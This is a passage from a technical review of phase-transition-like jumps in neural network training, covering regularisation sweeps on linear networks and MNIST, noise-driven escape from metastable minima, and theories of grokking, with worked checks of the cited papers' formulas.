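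Testing for hysteresis in the strict sense requires comparing rising and falling β, which this experiment does not do. In the linear theory, the basin around zero exists at every positive β, so fresh runs can collapse below the equal-loss point as well as above it. The β at which half the runs collapse depends on the initialisation scheme and has no fixed relation to the equal-loss point.

Neither of the 2025 studies sweeps β downwards. The closest experiment is in Ersoy and Wiesner's later paper, on noise-driven escape. They took linear networks that had lost a feature under a strong penalty and trained them under a weaker one. One network took about 5,500 epochs to recover the feature, whereas a randomly initialized network learned it in about 10. This is a single downward step, but it shows directly that the outcome at one β can depend on the previous β for thousands of epochs.

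### Handwritten digits

In December 2025, Ersoy and colleagues moved to a more realistic task, classifying the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard set of small images. Their network had two hidden layers of 128 sigmoid units each, with 118,282 weights and biases in total. The error was the cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct digit. They trained with Adam on batches of 64 images and stopped each run after five epochs without improvement.

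As β rose, the error made five marked jumps, T₁ to T₅. Ersoy and Wiesner had earlier found five in their MNIST sweep. After the last jump, the error was about 2.3, which is ln 10, the cross-entropy of a network that gives every digit a probability of one tenth. This confirms the sweep ended at a trivial solution. Smaller jumps became visible at higher magnification, so the count depends partly on what is considered a jump.

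Ersoy and colleagues also tracked the accuracy for each digit. At some transitions the network stopped recognising several digits at once, and at others only one. They interpreted the order in which the network stopped recognising digits as a hierarchy of features within it.

The link between features and digits is probably less direct than this suggests. Suppose a network loses the feature that separates 4s from 9s. It then gives both digits nearly the same scores, and it always chooses the one with the slightly higher score. Accuracy falls to zero for one digit and stays high for the other, even though the lost feature concerned both. A table of which digits the network confuses before and after each jump would show this better than the accuracy for each digit.

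Counting features gives only a loose check. The probabilities depend on differences between the ten output scores, nine of which are independent, so a linear network could have up to nine features and nine transitions. Five large jumps and some small ones are compatible with that, particularly if some features have nearly equal strengths. However, the theory is for squared error and does not strictly cover cross-entropy or sigmoid units.

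### Pathfinder

To steer a network towards places other than zero, Ersoy and colleagues replaced the penalty with β‖w − w_ref‖², where w_ref is any chosen set of weights. They call the resulting procedure Pathfinder:

1. Start from a trained network at β = 0.
2. Raise β by a small step.
3. Train to convergence on the error plus the shifted penalty, starting from the latest weights.
4. Repeat until the network is close to w_ref or β reaches a set maximum.

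With w_ref = 0, this is the ordinary annealed sweep. For any other w_ref, expanding the square gives the usual penalty plus the term −2β w·w_ref. This term favours weights that point along w_ref, much as a magnetic field favours one direction of magnetisation.

Pathfinder can be used to look for low-error routes between separately trained networks. The existence of such routes is called mode connectivity. Ersoy and colleagues trained five networks without a penalty, then pulled four of them towards the fifth. Values of β around one millionth were enough to move them, and the error fluctuated along the way by about a hundredth of its maximum of 2.3. Such a weak pull can move a network far only where the error rises gently, so the routes must be fairly flat. But a fluctuation of about 0.02 may not be small for this task, because a well-trained digit classifier can have a cross-entropy of that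 size.

Ersoy and colleagues say that the method takes less compute than training a whole curve between two networks, because each step is an ordinary training run. It still needs one run for each value of β.

### When two minima can coexist

Ersoy and colleagues attribute the jumps to places where the error surface curves downwards. We can make the condition exact. Let A and B be two minima of the regularised loss at the same β, and move from A to B in a straight line. If t is the distance travelled and e(t) is the error along the line, the second derivative of the loss is

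e″(t) + 2β,

because the squared norm along a straight line is t² plus a linear function of t. The slope of the loss is zero at both ends, so its second derivative must average to zero over the line. The average curvature of the error between two coexisting minima is therefore exactly −2β. Close to A and B the loss normally curves upwards, which means that e″ is above −2β there. Somewhere between them it must be below −2β.

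In the earlier one-weight example, E = 1 − 3w⁴ + 2w⁶, the two minima at β = 1.125 are at w = 0 and w = 0.87. The curvature of the error averages −2.25 between them. It is below this average from w = 0.27 to w = 0.73 and reaches −5.4 at its lowest.

The printed formula for the Hessian in the MNIST study adds β instead of 2β, which would halve the curvature required. The larger problem is that a concave stretch does not guarantee a second minimum, which also requires the slope of the loss to be zero at the right points. In the one-weight example, part of the error surface has a curvature below −2β for every β up to 2.7, but the second minimum disappears at β = 1.5. Between these values, the loss has a concave stretch but still slopes towards zero all the way.

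Ersoy and colleagues tested their account at T₄. They chose a w_ref between the network just before the jump and the network just after it, used Pathfinder to pull a network towards it, and tracked the 50 largest eigenvalues of the error's Hessian. Nine stayed well above zero, and the others were close to zero. The fiftieth became negative as the network approached w_ref. "Largest" presumably means largest in absolute value, because otherwise more than 118,000 directions would have to curve downwards.

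The shifted penalty suits this test because it can hold a network in a region that an ordinary sweep jumps across. The result shows that the error curves downwards near T₄, but not that the curvature is below −2β at the β where T₄ occurs. A continuous transition can also involve negative curvature. In the linear chain with two weights, for example, the curvature of the error falls to −1.6 without any coexisting minima. Comparing the most negative eigenvalue with −2β would therefore be more informative than checking its sign.

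### A formula that holds at every minimum

Ersoy and colleagues also give a formula for the β at which two minima have equal loss:

β = −∇E(w)·(w − w_ref) / (2‖w − w_ref‖²),

where ∇E is the gradient of the error. But this formula holds at every minimum of the loss, whether or not another minimum exists. At any minimum the total gradient is zero, so ∇E = −2β(w − w_ref). Substituting this into the right-hand side gives back whatever β was in use.

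In the one-weight example, with w_ref = 0 and N = w², the formula gives β = 6N(1 − N), the stationary-point condition found earlier. At N = 0.90 it gives β = 0.54, and a network trained at that β has N = 0.90, but no transition occurs there. At N = 0.75 it gives the equal-loss point, β = 1.125, but one must already know to evaluate it at N = 0.75.

The equal-loss point β* depends on both solutions, as the relation ΔE = β* × Δ‖w‖² shows. An experiment can find β* by following one solution as β rises and the other as β falls, then plotting both losses against β to see where they cross.

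### Do matching curves imply nested shells?

In the MNIST study, three networks that started from different weights at β = 0 had indistinguishable errors and losses at every β, and their jumps occurred at the same distances from the origin. Ersoy and colleagues conclude that the landscape consists of concentric phases around the origin.

The match is a useful check on the method, because it shows that the jumps are not accidents of one starting point. But it would occur on any error surface, with or without shells, if all three networks reached a global minimum at each β. They would then have the same loss L(β) and, away from kinks in L, the same squared norm, because the squared norm is the slope of L. Their errors would therefore match too.

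The networks could also have been following copies of one solution. Renumbering the units in a hidden layer changes neither the output nor the norm. Two layers of 128 units can be renumbered in about 10⁴³¹ ways, so three copies can be far apart in weight space and still match in every quantity the sweeps recorded. The curves would then be identical even if the minima were metastable.

A network's distance from the origin does not determine its phase. If all its weights are zero except the incoming weights of one hidden unit, its output does not depend on the input, and its error stays at 2.3 however large those weights are. Trivial networks therefore exist at every distance from the origin, alongside any accurate ones. The sweeps show how the best solutions change with their norm, so they give information about the trade-off curve between error and squared norm.

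Matching curves also do not show whether the best solutions are connected to each other. *Exploring the Loss Landscape of Regularized Neural Networks via Convex Duality* finds that, in regularised networks with one hidden layer and one output, the topology of the set of global minima changes with width. In *Geometry of Learning*, Ersoy and Wiesner were more cautious than the later study and said that a single path could not reveal the global structure of the surface.

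### Equal-loss points or limits of stability

A noise-free annealed sweep of the penalty should find the values at which solutions become unstable. In a linear network with three matrices, these values are 19 per cent higher than those at which two solutions have equal loss.

Two observations suggest that the MNIST jumps are at or near limits of stability. First, Ersoy and colleagues describe discontinuities in the regularised loss as well as in the error, and take them as typical of a zero-temperature transition. A real drop in the loss suggests that the network had stayed in a metastable minimum. Second, the jumps did not move in a run with ten times the usual learning rate (0.015 instead of 0.0015), although a shift smaller than the step in β would not have been visible. A higher learning rate normally adds noise, which should help a network leave a metastable minimum sooner.

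A sharper test would divide the rise in error at the jump by the fall in the penalty term, which is β times the fall in squared norm. The ratio is 1 if the jump happens at equal loss. For a linear network with three matrices and input variance 1, a jump at the limit of stability raises the error by (7/16)η² and lowers the penalty term by (9/16)η², so the ratio is 7/9, or about 0.78, whatever the feature's strength. Nonlinear networks will have a different ratio at the limit of stability, but a value clearly below 1 would still show that the jump came after the point of equal loss. Both 2025 studies recorded the error and the distance from zero at each β, so this test would need no new training.

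### Larger architectures

All of these sweeps used small, fully connected networks. Ersoy and colleagues expect similar transitions in convolutional networks and transformers, but they tested neither. No one appears to have published an annealed sweep that finds a series of such jumps in either architecture. The nearest result for a convolutional network is from Ziyin and colleagues, who reported that ResNet18 collapses and loses accuracy at large β. They did not show a series of steps or coexisting minima.

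## Experiments on escape: can training noise carry a model to the better solution?

Under the delay rule, a network trained without noise stays in a metastable minimum until that minimum disappears. Ordinary training is noisy because stochastic gradient descent computes each step from a small random batch of training examples. If this noise acted like heat, it would eventually carry the network over the barrier. One experiment on deep linear networks reports such escapes, but a theorem for a closely related task rules out escapes in that direction. The disagreement is over how much noise reaches a feature that the network has not learned.

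### Small batches as a temperature

Let r be the learning rate, B the batch size and c the variance, from one example to the next, of the gradient along some direction. Averaging over a batch reduces the variance to c/B, so each step adds a random displacement with variance r²c/B. One unit of training time contains 1/r steps, and the displacements add up to a variance of rc/B. A strongly damped particle at temperature T gains a variance of 2T per unit of time. The two match if

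T = rc/(2B).

This is the effective temperature. For a given c it depends only on the ratio of learning rate to batch size. The Kramers–Arrhenius law from chemistry then gives the average time to cross a barrier of height ΔE:

τ ≈ τ₀ exp(ΔE/T),

where τ₀ depends on the curvatures at the minimum and at the top of the barrier. With a barrier of 0.028 and T = 0.005, the exponential is about 270. Halving T raises it to about 73,000.

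The law works well when the noise really is uniform. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes*, prove that the time to reach the global minimum grows exponentially with 1/r, at a rate that depends on the worst trap along the way. They tested this on a function of two variables with three minima, adding Gaussian noise of fixed strength to every gradient. With 500 runs at each learning rate, a straight line of the logarithm of the time against 1/r had an R² of 0.99, and a line with the theoretical slope had 0.97. (R² is the share of the variation that a line accounts for.)

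Batch noise is harder to describe with a temperature. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, point out that the ratio r/B leaves out momentum, which multiplies the temperature by a further factor, and that the description fails for large batches. A larger problem is that c varies with the direction and the current weights, so a network has no single temperature.

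### Escape times in a trapped linear network

In June 2026, Ersoy and Wiesner measured escape times in a linear network with three weight matrices, hidden layers of 10 units and two features of strengths 0.9 and 0.8. They report 170 weights, although a network with two inputs and two outputs would have 140. The training set had 512 examples.

A network that started from a rank-1 state, with only the stronger feature left, took about 5,500 epochs to recover the weaker one when trained at β = 0.32, with r = 0.08 and B = 64, compared with about 10 epochs from random weights. From the trivial solution, the network took over 7,000 epochs to learn the first feature and over 10,000 in total. Each experiment was repeated with 50 random seeds.

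A test of the Arrhenius law started from the rank-1 state and varied r between 0.0005 and 0.005 at fixed batch size. The law predicts that ln τ is linear in B/r. A line through the five averages had an R² of 0.991, and its slope implied a barrier of 0.15 ± 0.05. The barrier calculated from the loss function was only 0.003. The paper attributes the difference to the many other directions in weight space.

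### Checking the barrier

Ersoy and Wiesner halve both terms of the loss, which halves every barrier but leaves the values of β unchanged. Their condition for a stationary point is s − η + βs^(−1/3) = 0, where s is the learned strength. For η = 0.8 and β = 0.32, its solutions are s = 0.093 at the saddle and s = 0.343 at the learned minimum. Putting them into the formula for the loss gives values that differ from the printed ones:

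| At β = 0.32, for the 0.8 feature | As printed | From the formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Strength at the saddle | 0.41 | 0.093 |
| Barrier from rank 1 to rank 2 | 0.003 | 0.028 |
| Rank-2 loss compared with rank 1 | lower | higher by 0.020 |

In the last and most important row, β = 0.32 is above the 0.8 feature's equal-loss point of 0.295, so the rank-1 solution already has the lower loss. An escape to rank 2 would lead to a more accurate but metastable solution. The barrier to returning to rank 1 is only 0.009, and thermal noise would favour the return.

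A different convention for β does not remove the discrepancy. One version of the loss in the paper omits a factor of three in the penalty, and taken literally it would make rank 2 the lower solution. But it would also put the limits of stability at 1.05 and 1.23. Ersoy and Wiesner observed transitions at 0.36 and 0.42, close to the limits of 0.351 and 0.411 that the other formulas give. In any three-matrix linear network, the limit of stability is 1.19 times the equal-loss point, so a transition at 0.36 implies an equal-loss point of at most about 0.30.

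The two appendices also differ on the direction of the sweep behind these transitions. One describes it as raising β, the other as lowering β in steps of 0.01. The values 0.36 and 0.42 fit a rising sweep, in which they are the first steps beyond the two limits. In a noise-free falling sweep, a network at zero would have stayed at zero. The caption for the trapping runs gives β = 0.03 instead of 0.32. At β = 0.03, rank 2 would indeed have the lower loss, but the barrier would be only 0.00002. A barrier of 0.003 would require a β of about 0.16.

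### How much the straight line shows

The corrected barrier of 0.028 reduces the discrepancy with the fitted value of 0.15 from a factor of 50 to about 5. The proposed explanation cannot account for the remaining discrepancy. In the Kramers–Langer formula, which extends the Arrhenius law to many dimensions, the other directions multiply the escape time by a factor that does not depend on temperature. This factor shifts the fitted line up or down but does not change its slope, which determines the fitted barrier. Ersoy and Wiesner also get the sign of the correction wrong, because a saddle that is wide in the other directions is easier to cross and should shorten the escape time.

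Calculating the barrier from the slope requires converting r/B to a temperature. Ersoy and Wiesner based this conversion on the trace of the gradient covariance, which sums the noise over all directions. But escape depends on the noise along the route over the barrier, which can be much weaker.

An R² of 0.991 is also weaker evidence of a barrier than it seems. Time was measured in epochs of eight steps each, so even a plain downhill path takes a number of epochs proportional to 1/r. If there had been no barrier and the five escape times had been exactly proportional to 1/r, the same fit would still have had an R² of 0.91.

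The law is also hard to reconcile with the range of learning rates. The trapping run, with its 5,500-epoch wait, used r = 0.08, which gives B/r = 800, while in the sweep B/r ranged from 12,800 to 128,000. The exponent ΔE/T is proportional to B/r, so it was 160 times as large at the far end of the sweep as in the trapping run. An exponent of 5 in the trapping run would become 800, and no network would have escaped. Since the networks in the sweep did escape, the exponent in the trapping run must, under this law, have been far below 1, and the barrier would then be too small to explain a wait of 5,500 epochs.

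### Why an unlearned feature receives no noise

In a chain of three weights with output w₁w₂w₃x, the gradient of one example's squared error with respect to w₁ is

−2(y − w₁w₂w₃x) · x · w₂w₃.

The last factor is the product of the other layers. If all three weights are zero, the gradient is zero for every example, so the choice of batch adds no noise. If all three have a small size σ, the random part of the gradient is proportional to σ² and the local temperature to σ⁴. The penalty is the same for every batch, so it adds no noise.

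When the temperature varies along the route, the exponent ΔE/T becomes a sum of small rises in loss, each divided by the temperature at that point. Near zero, the slope of the loss is proportional to σ and the temperature to σ⁴, so the sum grows as 1/σ² as the starting point approaches zero. Halving the initial weights makes the exponent about four times as large, and it is infinite if the weights start at exactly zero. The penalty also keeps shrinking the weights, so a network that doesn't escape early has almost no chance of escaping later.

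The same happens to the second feature in a rank-1 state. Ziyin's mirror argument implies that batch noise can change the direction of the learned feature but cannot make the model begin learning another.

Ersoy and Wiesner's settings let us estimate how fast the chance of escape disappears. At r = 0.08 and β = 0.32, the penalty multiplies unused weights by 0.974 at every step. In 500 epochs, less than a tenth of the observed wait, they would shrink by a factor of about 10⁴⁵. Rounding errors might stop the decay, perhaps near 10⁻⁸, but the weights at the saddle have a size of 0.45 per layer, tens of millions of times larger. With β = 0.03, as in the caption, the weights would shrink by a similar factor over the whole 5,500 epochs. Batch noise alone therefore does not account for the reported escapes at either value of β.

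### One-way jumps

Wang and Jacot formalized this loss of noise in 2023 by proving that the rank in matrix completion can fall but not rise again. The theorem requires three or more matrices, hidden layers wide enough not to limit the rank, and a small enough penalty and learning rate. For each rank r, they define a region of weight space where the layers are nearly balanced, the weights are bounded and all but r of the singular values are close to zero. A network that enters this region never leaves it, no matter which table entries are drawn in training. From any starting point, a network has a positive probability of reaching the region for any given rank of at least 1.

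The chain with three weights shows why the region is closed. Suppose every weight is at most σ in size, and |(y − w₁w₂w₃x)x| is at most M for every training example. In one step, the data can increase a weight by at most 2rMσ², while the penalty reduces a weight of size σ by 2rβσ. If σ is below β/M, the penalty is always stronger, even if every batch pushes the weights to grow. With β = 0.32 and M = 8, weights below 0.04 can never recover. With two matrices, both effects are proportional to σ, so no such region exists unless β exceeds M. The argument also needs M to be finite. If training drew new Gaussian examples at every step instead of reusing a fixed set, a run of extreme examples could in principle restart the feature, though this would be extremely unlikely.

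The downward jump requires a run of draws from the same r columns, long enough for the penalty to shrink the weights that produce the other columns. In a 2 × 2 table with a penalty strength of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.2, the run would have to last roughly 50 steps. Each step has a one-in-two chance of continuing the run, so the probability of the whole run is about 10⁻¹⁵.

The wait for a jump was far shorter in the experiments. Wang and Jacot used a 2 × 2 table with ones on the diagonal, a small number ε in one off-diagonal entry and the other entry missing. Filling in 1/ε makes the rank 1, but gradient descent usually fills in a small number and ends at rank 2. With ε = 0.25 and the settings above, a three-matrix network jumped to rank 1 after about 2,000 steps. They also copied the network at various times and trained the copies with a much weaker penalty and a lower learning rate.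 Only the copies made after the jump got the missing entry right.

With ε = 0.1, none of five three-matrix networks jumped within 5,000 steps, while all five four-matrix networks did. The runs are therefore evidence that downward jumps happen, but most of these jumps probably don't follow the unlikely sequence in the proof. The runs are weaker evidence that upward jumps are impossible, because the strong penalty and high learning rate may put the runs outside the range of the theorem.

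Wang and Jacot conclude that thermal noise is the wrong model for this process. Thermal noise would make the network spend more time in minima with lower loss, but under their theorem, rank determines where the network ends up. If training continued for long enough, the network would reach rank 1 even when the true table had a higher rank, so they recommend stopping training before that happens.

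### When the noise depends on the loss

Noise can also fade once the network has learned a feature well. The gradient of a squared error is proportional to the residual, the difference between output and target, so the noise is zero if the network fits every example exactly. In the three-weight chain with a target of exactly ηx, the variance of the noise in each weight is proportional to s^(4/3)(η − s)², where s is the learned strength. This variance is zero at s = 0 and s = η, and highest at s = 0.4η. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) reports the same pattern for wider networks with balanced layers and aligned data, where the noise along a feature peaks before the network has fully learned it, then decays to zero. The noise mainly changed how long each stage of learning took, not the order in which the network learned the features.

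Meng, Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic of Stochastic Gradient Descent with State-Dependent Noise*, had already argued that noise of varying strength makes the escape time grow as a power of the barrier height instead of exponentially. Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, then linked the strength of the noise to the loss itself. For a squared error near a minimum, they found the noise variance to be roughly proportional to the loss L times its curvature h, which gives a local temperature of rhL/B. Adding up the small rises in loss, each divided by this temperature, gives

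(B/(rh)) × ln(L_saddle/L_min).

The exponential of a logarithm is a power, so apart from corrections the escape time is

τ ∝ (L_saddle/L_min)^(B/(rh)).

The escape time now depends on the ratio of the loss at the top of the barrier to the loss at the minimum, not on their difference. For example, if two minima have the same barrier of 0.03 but losses of 0.03 and 0.30, the ratios are 2 and 1.1. If the exponent B/(rh) is 10, the factors in the escape time are 1,024 and 2.6. A uniform temperature would give both minima the same factor.

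Mori and colleagues confirmed that noise is proportional to loss late in training, for a fully connected network on pictures of clothing and a convolutional network on CIFAR10. They tested the escape formula less directly, by measuring how long the loss took to rise above a chosen multiple of its minimum. The times followed the predicted power laws in linear regression. The times also did so in a network with 10 hidden units that classified handwritten digits as even or odd, after the researchers set the number of strongly curved directions to 9, close to their rough estimate of 10. Neither test measured the time to cross a barrier, because linear regression has no barrier and the researchers could not identify when a crossing occurred in the digit network.

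The power law is consistent with the straight line that Ersoy and Wiesner found, because the learning rate appears in the exponent and ln τ is therefore still linear in B/r. The power law is in the ratio of the losses, although Huang and Deng describe it as a power-law dependence on the learning rate. An experiment to distinguish the two laws would have to vary the loss at the minimum while keeping the barrier and the curvature fixed.

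The theory of Mori and colleagues agrees with Wang and Jacot when applied to an unlearned feature. With three or more matrices, the error has no curvature at zero, and Mori and colleagues find no noise along flat directions. The regularised loss does curve there, but only because of the penalty, which adds no noise.

*Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) keeps Kramers' formula but allows a different temperature in each valley. It calculates the escape rates between a sharp and a flat valley, and finds that the network favours the flat one more strongly than it would at a single temperature.

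### Can the two results be reconciled?

Ladewig and colleagues cite both papers for the claim that noise can free a network from a local minimum in rare cases. Both papers describe escapes, but in opposite directions. Strictly, they do not contradict each other, because the theorem covers matrix completion with a small penalty, while the experiment used Gaussian data with a strong penalty. But Wang and Jacot expect their result to extend to ordinary squared error, and the argument for the three-weight chain does not depend on the task.

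One possible difference is that the trapped weights were not close enough to zero. In another run, Ersoy and Wiesner trained a rank-1 network on only 25 examples with β = 0.0025 and r = 0.1, and it began to learn the second feature after about 1,500 epochs. They give the batch size as 64. If every step used all 25 examples, there was no batch noise to drive an escape. At this β the barrier is at a size of only 0.003 per layer. If the checkpoint had left weights of about 0.01 in the second direction, and the feature had its full strength of 0.8 in the training data, plain descent would have made these weights grow over roughly 1,500 epochs. Leftover weights can't explain the wait at β = 0.32 in the same way, because a network that starts slightly above that saddle moves away from it within tens of epochs unless it is almost perfectly balanced.

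Gaussian noise added directly to the weights can also start a feature from zero, because it does not shrink with σ. The theorem of Azizian and colleagues requires some noise in every direction at every point, which batch noise does not provide in an unlearned direction. Random changes to the labels would not help, because they enter through the residual and the gradient still multiplies them by the product of the other layers. They sustain noise only for features that the network has learned.

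The length of training matters as well, because an ordinary training run can't distinguish a very slow escape from an impossible one. *Learning Rate Decay Can Exponentially Accelerate SGD for Global Optimization* (2026) proves that with Gaussian noise and a fixed learning rate, the expected time to leave a local minimum is at least exponential in 1/r. *Convergence, Sticking and Escape* (2025) shows that if training lasts long enough for the network to settle but stops well before such times, it ends near the local minimum of the basin where it started.

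Two controls would help to decide between these explanations. Training from the same checkpoint on the full data set, without batches, would show whether the escapes need noise. Recording the size of the unlearned weights during the wait would show whether they decay as the theory predicts. The spread of the 50 escape times would also help. In thermal escape, the chance of leaving is the same in every epoch, so the standard deviation of the waiting times is about equal to their mean. If the noise fades with the weights, escapes should occur early or not at all.

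## Grokking: is delayed generalisation a first-order transition?

Grokking is a sudden improvement in generalisation during a single training run, whereas a first-order transition is an abrupt change in the best solution as a setting varies. Some researchers explain grokking by such a transition, and others by slow movement along a path with no barrier. Most of the evidence comes from networks trained on small arithmetic tables.

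*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported the effect in small transformers, the type of network used in language models. In the most striking run, a transformer learned division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. It trained on half of the 9,312 possible equations, with each number written as an arbitrary symbol. Its accuracy on that half was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half hardly improved until 100,000 steps, and took nearly a million to reach the same level.

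The delay grows quickly as the training set shrinks. On a similar task, combining permutations of five objects, networks trained on 25 to 30 per cent of the table took 40 to 50 per cent longer to generalise for every percentage point of data removed. At that rate, removing six points would make the delay about nine times as long. The time needed to fit the training data hardly changed.

The division run had no weight decay, so β was zero and the penalty could not have created a metastable minimum. Some networks also generalised with full-batch training and no added noise, at least when the training set was large. Weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes, and noise helped too. An explanation of grokking therefore has to allow weight decay and noise to speed it up without requiring either.

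### Delay without a second minimum

Linear regression with weight decay can grok even though it has only one minimum, so a run has no other minimum to escape from. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting smooth curves. They also induced it on arithmetic tasks by adding input dimensions that carried spurious information. Ersoy and Wiesner cite another case, a solvable linear model by Levi, Beck and Bar-Sinai.

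An example with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose the target equals the first input. The second input is irrelevant and happens to be zero in every training example, but it varies with variance 1 in new ones. The weights start at w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 10, with β = 0.001. The training data pull w₁ to about 1 within a few units of time. They have no effect on w₂, which only the penalty shrinks, as 10e^(−2βt). If a prediction within 0.5 of the target counts as correct, the accuracies are:

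| Time | w₂ | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.90 | 100% | 4% |
| 500 | 3.68 | 100% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 1.35 | 100% | 29% |
| 1,500 | 0.50 | 100% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 0.18 | 100% | 99% |

On the logarithmic time axis common in plots of grokking, test accuracy stays low while training time increases more than a hundredfold, then rises steeply. But w₂ decays smoothly throughout, and the loss has no barrier.

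Neural networks can behave similarly. In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) prove that grokking occurs in several settings with large initial weights and small weight decay. Early in training, the network tends towards solutions that overfit, but a different tendency later takes over and quickly corrects this. The later tendency comes mainly from weight decay, but they note that training without it can have a similar effect, perhaps less sharply, which would allow grokking at β = 0.

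Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, study gradient flow with small weight decay for a wide class of losses. They show that the weights first move almost as if there were no weight decay, until they reach a set of points where the gradient of the error is zero. At a time of order 1/β, the weights begin to drift slowly along this set towards smaller norm.

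In June 2026, Luo, Gagné and colleagues (2026), in *A Stochastic-Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking*, derived a formula for the delay under Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients. In their picture, the initial weights lie on a thin outer shell, memorising solutions on a shell inside it, and generalising solutions in a core. For learning rate r, the leading term of the delay in steps is

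(s / (2rβ)) × ln(ρ_M/ρ_G),

where ρ_M is the norm at which the network first fits the training data, ρ_G is the norm at which it first generalises, and s comes from Adam's rescaling. The two-weight example follows the same formula, with s = 1 and two values of w₂ in place of the norms.

Luo and colleagues tested the formula on networks with one hidden layer of 512 units, which learned permutations of five objects and addition modulo 127. In ten runs at each setting, the delay changed with learning rate and penalty as predicted. The formula doesn't explain why memorising solutions have the larger norm, because the theory assumes the arrangement of shells. It also doesn't explain why slightly less data lengthens the delay so much.

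### Comparing the norms of two solutions

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, had already linked grokking to the weight norm. Plotted against the norm, training loss is typically L-shaped and test loss U-shaped. A network that starts with a large norm can therefore fit the training data immediately, but it generalises only after its norm shrinks. They used this mismatch to induce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on arithmetic tasks.

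Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain why a smaller norm should favour generalisation. A circuit is a part of a network that carries out one algorithm. They suppose that a network can contain both a memorising circuit, which stores the training examples, and a generalising circuit, which computes the answer. A circuit is efficient if it produces large output scores from weights of small norm. Each additional training example makes the memorising circuit less efficient but doesn't affect the generalising one, so there should be a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient. Above that size, grokking occurs if the network also learns the generalising circuit more slowly than the memorising one.

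This comparison fits the picture of L(β) as the lowest of many straight lines. If two solutions fit the training data equally well, their lines have the same height at β = 0, and the line for the solution with the smaller norm is lower at every positive β. Their order can therefore change with the number of examples but not with β. Varma and colleagues accordingly predict that the critical dataset size does not depend on weight decay.

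Whether the best solution jumps at the critical size depends on how norm grows with output. Suppose the circuits use separate weights, and producing an output score of size s takes a squared norm of P²s^(2/κ), where κ acts like depth and P is smaller for the more efficient circuit. If κ is below 2, splitting the score between the circuits takes less norm than using only one, so the best solution is a mixture that changes smoothly. A mixture takes more norm when κ is above 2, so the best solution switches from one circuit to the other. Linear networks similarly need at least three matrices for a jump. Varma and colleagues reproduced grokking in a simulation with κ = 1.2 and a memorising circuit with twice the P of the generalising one. With those values, the best mixture gets eight times as much of the score from the generalising circuit as from the memorising one.

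To test the critical size, Varma and colleagues trained transformers on all 12,769 sums modulo 113 until they generalised, then continued training on a small subset. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, while training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this ungrokking. Changing the strength of weight decay barely affected the results, as predicted, and most of the other arithmetic and permutation tasks behaved similarly.

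Ungrokking is good evidence that the number of examples determines which solution training favours, but it is less clear that the favoured solution changes abruptly. At intermediate subset sizes, networks settled at middling accuracy. When Varma and colleagues compared networks of equal norm, the accuracy and the balance between the circuits changed smoothly with dataset size. A transformer multiplies more than two weight matrices along its main path, so the simple argument above predicts an abrupt switch. Varma and colleagues suspect, for other reasons, that there are many generalising circuits with slightly different efficiencies, which may explain the mixtures.

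The final state also depended on the starting point. Networks that had already generalised reached about 70 per cent accuracy on subsets of 800 to 1,000 examples, whereas a run from random weights reached this level with about 2,000. In every comparison, the network that started from the generalising solution ended with the lower training loss. This looks like hysteresis, with dataset size as the control parameter. However, Varma and colleagues expect that many of the runs from random weights would have generalised with more training, so slow progress could explain the difference instead of a metastable minimum.

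One of these slow runs is hard to explain by drift alone. The network was trained on 1,532 examples, and its test accuracy stayed at about 55 per cent for ten million steps before rising to 100 per cent. With the settings used, weight decay shrinks an unused weight by a factor of e in about 1,000 steps, so ordinary drift would have finished thousands of times sooner. Varma and colleagues suggest that the network eventually learned a more efficient circuit. A long-lived metastable state is another possibility, but they did not look for a barrier.

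### An equilibrium theory with a mixed phase

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) makes the most explicit case for a first-order transition. Its theory describes networks trained with added noise until they reach equilibrium, so the quantity that varies is the noise, the number of examples or the width of the network, not the training time.

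In their first model, a network with one hidden layer learns a target that depends on a single direction in input space, mostly linearly but with a small cubic part. The order parameter is the overlap between a hidden unit's weights and the target direction. The transition depends on the combination

u = n²σ_a² / (σ⁴dN),

where n is the number of examples, d the number of inputs, N the number of hidden units, σ² the noise strength and σ_a² a measure of the size of the output weights. At small u, the overlaps fluctuate around zero. At u ≈ 30.2, two more states, with overlaps near +1 and −1, become equally favourable.

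Rubin and colleagues tested this with ensembles of 200 networks, starting from n = 3,000, d = 150, N = 700 and σ_a² = 8/N. For these values, u reaches 30.2 at σ² = 0.18. As they scaled up the model, a sharp change developed at about this noise strength, and the networks began to learn the cubic part. A network of infinite width, which cannot adapt its hidden units in this way, would need about half a million examples to learn it.

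During the transition, the network enters a mixed phase in which some hidden units have learned the feature and others have not. Units that learn the feature reduce the remaining error, which makes it less advantageous for other units to learn it too. Rubin and colleagues compare this to compressing water vapour, where droplets relieve the pressure as they form, so vapour and liquid coexist over a range of volumes.

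Their second model learns addition modulo a prime. For the prime 401, the mixed phase begins at σ² = 0.227 and ends at 0.175, and the remaining error falls by 30 per cent between these values. The fall is continuous, with a kink at each end, so even an exact first-order transition in the units need not make the network's error jump.

The theory has two gaps as an explanation of grokking. It doesn't include training time, so it can't predict how long a network will train before it generalises. It also replaces sums over training examples with averages over all possible inputs, which removes the difference between training and test error. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge this and report that hidden units still learn the feature on finite datasets, where that difference exists. The theory shows that more data or less noise can abruptly favour new features. Applying it to a training curve requires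 assuming that training time acts like the amount of data or the noise level.

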